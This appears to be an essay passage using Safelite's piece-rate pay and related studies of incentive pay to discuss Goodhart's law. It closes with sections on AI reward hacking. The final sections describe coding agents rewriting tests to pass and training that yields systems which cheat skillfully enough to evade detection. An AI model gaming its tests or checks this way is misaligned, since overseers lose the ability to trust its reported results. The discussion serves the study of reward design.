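The extra hours add $136.50 to the second employee's pay for hours worked and reduce his top-up by the same amount, so he earns nothing extra for working on Saturday. The same thing happens under any plan that pays the higher of an hourly guarantee and piece-rate earnings. Once an installer's piece-rate earnings exceed the guarantee, his pay no longer depends on his hours.

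Safelite's lawyer accepted the arithmetic but argued that nothing in the record suggested this had actually happened. The company also pointed out that its guarantee was well above the minimum wage. Gee answered that whether it had happened affected only how much Safelite might owe, and that a generous guarantee did not excuse the company from paying for each additional hour. She ruled that the plan did not satisfy California's minimum-wage rule or ensure overtime pay or separate pay for rest breaks. She also found that Safelite's pay slips broke California law because they did not list the number of jobs or the rate for each.

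Gee ruled for Safelite on two other claims, upholding its meal break policy and its deductions for warranty work. The case therefore left installers liable for defects, although Safelite lost on its failure to pay for uncounted hours.

The $8.2 million settlement received preliminary approval in May 2019. Top Class Actions reports that it could cover more than 1,000 workers, which comes to less than $8,200 each before legal fees. Safelite continued to deny liability. In 2013 it had settled an earlier California class action, *Lewis v. Safelite*, over wages, overtime and meal breaks since late 2007. In *Young v. Safelite Fulfillment Inc* (2020), where Safelite also denied liability, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington approved a $75,000 settlement for 120 installers on the same plan in Washington State.

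When Safelite paid by the hour, it paid for the time installers spent waiting for a dispatcher or driving back for the right windshield. Under the piece-rate plan, an installer earning more than the guaranteed wage bore that cost himself. Safelite still lost the job he might have done in that time, but it had less reason than before to fix delays that installers could not control.

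## What the case shows about Goodhart's law, at work and in AI

Safelite looks like a counterexample to Goodhart's law. The argument runs like this:

1. Safelite based its installers' pay on a proxy, the number of glass units they fitted.
2. Installers then fitted more glass, about 44 percent more per worker by Lazear's main estimate.
3. Profit rose too, and one large insurer reported more satisfied customers.
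4. Rewarding a proxy therefore need not defeat the goal behind it.

One genuine example is enough to show that paying for measured output can work. The rise in output at Safelite is well documented, but the other premises need qualifying. The incentive to install more units was weaker than $20 a unit suggests, because the guaranteed wage left a typical installer close to the point where extra work began to increase earnings. Safelite also charged installers for faulty work, so pay never depended on the number of units alone.

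The evidence on profit and satisfaction is the weakest, because other changes at the firm could explain both. Silverman and Perekoppi, in *The High Quality of Piece Rate*, studied technicians at a home-services firm, whose work resembles that of Safelite's mobile installers. Technicians on piece rates finished jobs faster than those on hourly wages and had similar defect rates, but their customers were less satisfied. This is some reason to think that better scheduling, rather than the pay plan, made Safelite's customers happier.

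### A universal law and a conditional one

If Lazear is right about profits, Safelite is a counterexample to the universal form of Goodhart's law, the claim that rewarding any proxy damages the goal. The case is consistent with a conditional form, in which rewarding a proxy damages the goal when people have an easier way to raise the proxy than by serving the goal, and whoever pays them can't detect this or make them bear the loss. Baker's condition is much the same idea expressed mathematically. Safelite's earlier bonus for opening stores, which Hall and colleagues describe, failed in this way because a manager could earn it with a store that customers couldn't find.

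The law also has a weaker reading, in which a measure only becomes less informative once people are paid for it. Safelite's records are consistent with this reading. Suppose installations per worker rose by 44 percent while haste made each one worth 5 percent less to the firm. The count would overstate the gain, but the value of the work would still rise by about 37 percent, leaving Safelite much better off.

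Lazear claimed too much when he wrote in 1996 that his data "unambiguously refuted" the view that paying for output may reduce it, because a single firm can't refute a claim about what may happen elsewhere. He was more careful about piece rates in general, calling Safelite "only one data point" and "one where the case for piece rates seems especially strong". He argued that firms that still pay by the hour presumably find that cheaper monitoring and perhaps better quality outweigh the lost output.

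### Output that nobody had ordered

In the 1940s, 90 percent of workers in American shoe manufacturing earned piece rates. By the late 1990s fewer than 25 percent did, according to Helper, Kleiner and Wang (2010) in *Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing*. Freeman and Kleiner (1998) studied one shoe firm in *The Last American Shoe Manufacturers*, and Helper and colleagues give figures for the same firm, which they call Big Foot. The firm made work shoes and sports boots at two unionized plants in the Midwest. Starting in April 1990, it gradually moved its production lines from piece rates to hourly pay.

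Output fell, as Lazear would have predicted. Helper and colleagues estimate an 18 percent drop for a given number of workers, but their regression also lets the effect change over time, and the implied drop is nearer 12 percent when the two plants completed the switch. Managers had not expected so sharp a fall and had to schedule up to ten hours of overtime a week. Yet profit, measured as sales minus materials and labor, rose 18 percent.

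Several costs of the piece rate had been hidden from the productivity figures:

- Workers could produce more by skimping on quality or using extra material, so the firm paid people to inspect their work. Monthly Labor Review's *Productivity down, costs down?* (2005) points out that the headcount used to calculate productivity left the inspectors out. After the switch, Big Foot cut six inspection jobs in each plant, and the cost of materials per pair fell by at least 17 percent.
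- Experienced workers avoided new styles, because they earned less while they were learning to make them. Big Foot introduced about six new styles a year under piece rates and thirteen under hourly pay.
- Workers had no reason to stop when they had made enough. Actual output came closer to the production plan once the firm stopped paying by the pair.

This comparison is less clean than Lazear's because Big Foot also reorganized its production lines, trained workers for several jobs and lowered the wage for new hires. The lower wage alone would have raised profit. Helper and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of the pay system. But the case shows that output per worker and profit can move in opposite directions, so Safelite's 44 percent gain doesn't by itself prove success.

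Shaw and Lazear mention the shoe maker in a footnote as a contrast to Safelite. Paying for output probably worked better at Safelite partly because customers ordered every installation, so installers could not build up unsold stock. The work also changed little from year to year, so Safelite didn't have to renegotiate rates whenever fashions changed.

### Quality the employer could not see

An experiment in China changed only the pay and measured quality directly. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) worked with 126 employees at five factories making clocks, alarms and GPS devices in Fujian province. The employees worked alone on simple tasks such as packaging. Managers recorded how many units each employee finished, but inspected at most 5 percent of the units and did not record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked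 every unit and traced it to the worker responsible.

After a baseline period, half the workers, chosen at random, could earn a bonus for each unit above an hourly target. The other half received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. The two groups then swapped. The bonus came to about 40 percent of base pay, and its effects depended heavily on how the factory normally paid its workers.

| Workers' normal pay | Change in output with bonus | Change in defect rate with bonus |
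|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Piece rate | +3.7% | No significant change |
| All workers | +16.2% | +72.4% |

Hong and colleagues think the workers on piece rates were already producing nearly as much as they could. Safelite's installers had previously been paid by the hour, like the workers whose defect rate almost doubled, so one would expect quality at Safelite to suffer unless something prevented it. Hong and colleagues point to the rule that made installers redo faulty work at their own expense.

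They also cite an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, where a bonus for quantity did not lower quality on tasks whose quality the managers could observe. The tasks were different, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it is good evidence that detection matters.

A higher defect rate does not prove that the bonus was a mistake. Suppose 1 percent of a factory's clocks were faulty before the bonus. If output rose by 29 percent and the defect rate by 97 percent, the factory would make about 28 percent more sound clocks and two and a half times as many faulty ones. The factory would gain if it could replace the faulty clocks cheaply, but lose if they angered a wholesaler.

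### Revenue at the customer's expense

Revenue is usually a closer proxy for profit than a count of units, but employees can raise it in ways that customers would object to. In *Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships*, Jackson and Schneider (2013) studied 11 repair shops in an American chain. Mechanics on commission received an average of 17.6 percent of the revenue they brought in, or an hourly wage if that was higher, a formula much like Safelite's.

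Jackson and Schneider studied what happened when the chain raised a mechanic's commission by one percentage point. They compared this with an experiment at three randomly chosen shops, where the owner asked mechanics to complete and hand in an inspection checklist for as many cars as they comfortably could.

| | Commission up one point | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +11.7% | +20.2% |
| Repairs per visit | No clear change | +9% |
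| Time worked per week | No clear change | +9% |
| Value of repairs recommended | No clear change | +51% |
| Correlation between a repair's price rank and the rank of its increase | 0.85 | −0.04 |

With a higher commission, mechanics did more expensive repairs and fewer cheap ones, such as replacing wipers and lights. They did not service more cars, do more repairs overall or work longer. Since the value of the repairs they recommended had not changed, Jackson and Schneider concluded that the mechanics had become better at talking customers into the expensive ones, a "pushy salesman" effect. Checklists led to more thorough inspections, but mechanics completed them for only a third of cars and stopped using them once the owner stopped collecting them.

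Whether the commission failed depends on whose goal we mean. The chain got more revenue, and customers were as likely as before to come back within six months. A driver who was pressed into a brake job she could have put off may think it failed. The evidence on commissions is weaker than the evidence on checklists, because the chain did not choose at random whose commission to raise. A Safelite installer had less room to press customers into extra work, since most had ordered the glass before he arrived.

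### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Developers who train an AI system with a reward face a problem similar to an employer's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward to a contract that can't list everything that matters. An employer who asks a worker to carry boxes across a room doesn't need to mention walking around the vase in the middle. Common sense, custom and law fill in the missing terms, but a robot trained only to move boxes has none of these to rely on. Safelite's pay plan was incomplete too, and a California court in effect added a term when it required separate pay for hours that the piece rate left out.

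Lazear studied only people, so applying his result to AI is an inference. The comparison with contracts makes it reasonable to look for the same conditions in AI, but we can't use it to work out how often AI systems meet them.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain how a proxy can track a goal in ordinary behavior and fail when a system optimizes it. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and serving the true goal worse than ordinary behavior did. Let *P* be the proxy and *G* the goal, each measured in standard deviations from its ordinary average, and let *r* be their positive correlation in ordinary behavior. Let *D* be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new behavior departs from the old. It is zero if nothing changes and grows quickly when the system often does things that used to be rare. We can derive a lower limit on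 the gain in the goal in three steps.

1. Split the proxy into a part that follows the goal and a remainder *N* that is uncorrelated with it in ordinary behavior: *P* = *rG* + √(1 − *r*²) × *N*.
2. The gain in the proxy is then Δ*P* = *r*Δ*G* + √(1 − *r*²) × Δ*N*.
3. The remainder can rise by at most √*D*, so Δ*G* ≥ [Δ*P* − √((1 − *r*²)*D*)]/*r*.

If a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal and rises by one standard deviation, the goal must rise by at least 0.63 standard deviations when *D* is 1. When *D* is 9, the lower limit is −0.34, so the same rise in the proxy does not guarantee any gain. A high correlation is reassuring only while behavior stays fairly close to what it was when someone measured the correlation.

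Under piece rates, output at Safelite stayed close to levels already seen under hourly pay. Installers' average output rose by only about 0.4 of the standard deviation of output under hourly pay. Many hourly workers had already been producing as much as the new average, and managers knew what that level of output was worth to the firm.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalizing an AI system for departing too far from familiar behavior. In simulations that included traffic control and blood-sugar control, this worked better than the usual penalty, which compares only the probabilities of individual actions. But such a penalty also discourages good solutions that nobody has tried.

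### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics that drawback would be serious, because the aim is often to find an argument nobody has thought of. Fortunately, mathematicians have an unusually good proxy for correctness in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, however strange the argument looks. An AI system can therefore search very hard for a proof that Lean accepts without sacrificing correctness. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement may not express the theorem people had in mind, so somebody still has to read it.

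An AI system can also write a proof in ordinary prose, which lacks this protection, so readers have to look for errors themselves.

A correct proof can also be a proxy for understanding why a theorem is true, which is what mathematicians usually want. A long proof can be correct without making the reason any clearer.

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether anyone has learned from it. Understanding, like the adhesive bond behind a windshield, matters but isn't counted. Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests that the effect of pursuing more solutions depends on whether solving problems and understanding the proofs compete for the same attention. More solutions could bring more understanding if mathematicians study the new proofs, but understanding may suffer if a race for solutions draws people and money away from explaining them.

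### How AI systems differ from installers

An installer who wants to cheat can do little more than rush the job or skip a step. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests may be able to rewrite the tests, which is like an installer editing Safelite's job records. Installers also get tired, and many settled for the guaranteed wage, but training has no comparable stopping point. It reinforces whatever scores well over many attempts, so a shortcut the system first finds by accident can become its normal way of working. In the terms of *Correlated Proxies*, *D* can become very large.

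Detection is in some ways easier with AI. A developer can record everything an agent does, give it the same task again and check every result, as Hong and colleagues' inspectors did with the clocks. No employer could watch installers so closely. But when agents produce more than people can read, the developer has to rely on other programs to check the work, and passing those checks is another proxy that an agent can learn to satisfy.

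Penalties also work differently for AI. An installer who breaks a windshield loses money, and he can weigh that loss before he decides to hurry. An AI system has no wages to lose, but developers can lower its reward during training, which makes similar behavior less likely later. However large the penalty, this works only for the cheating they catch. If they catch only clumsy cheating, training may produce a system that cheats more skillfully.

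Careless installers at Safelite also faced some pressure from colleagues, because those colleagues repaired the faulty work without pay. When several AI agents work together, one agent's cheating doesn't hurt the others unless the developer reduces their rewards for it. If the whole team shares one reward, undetected cheating even raises the score of the agents that worked honestly.
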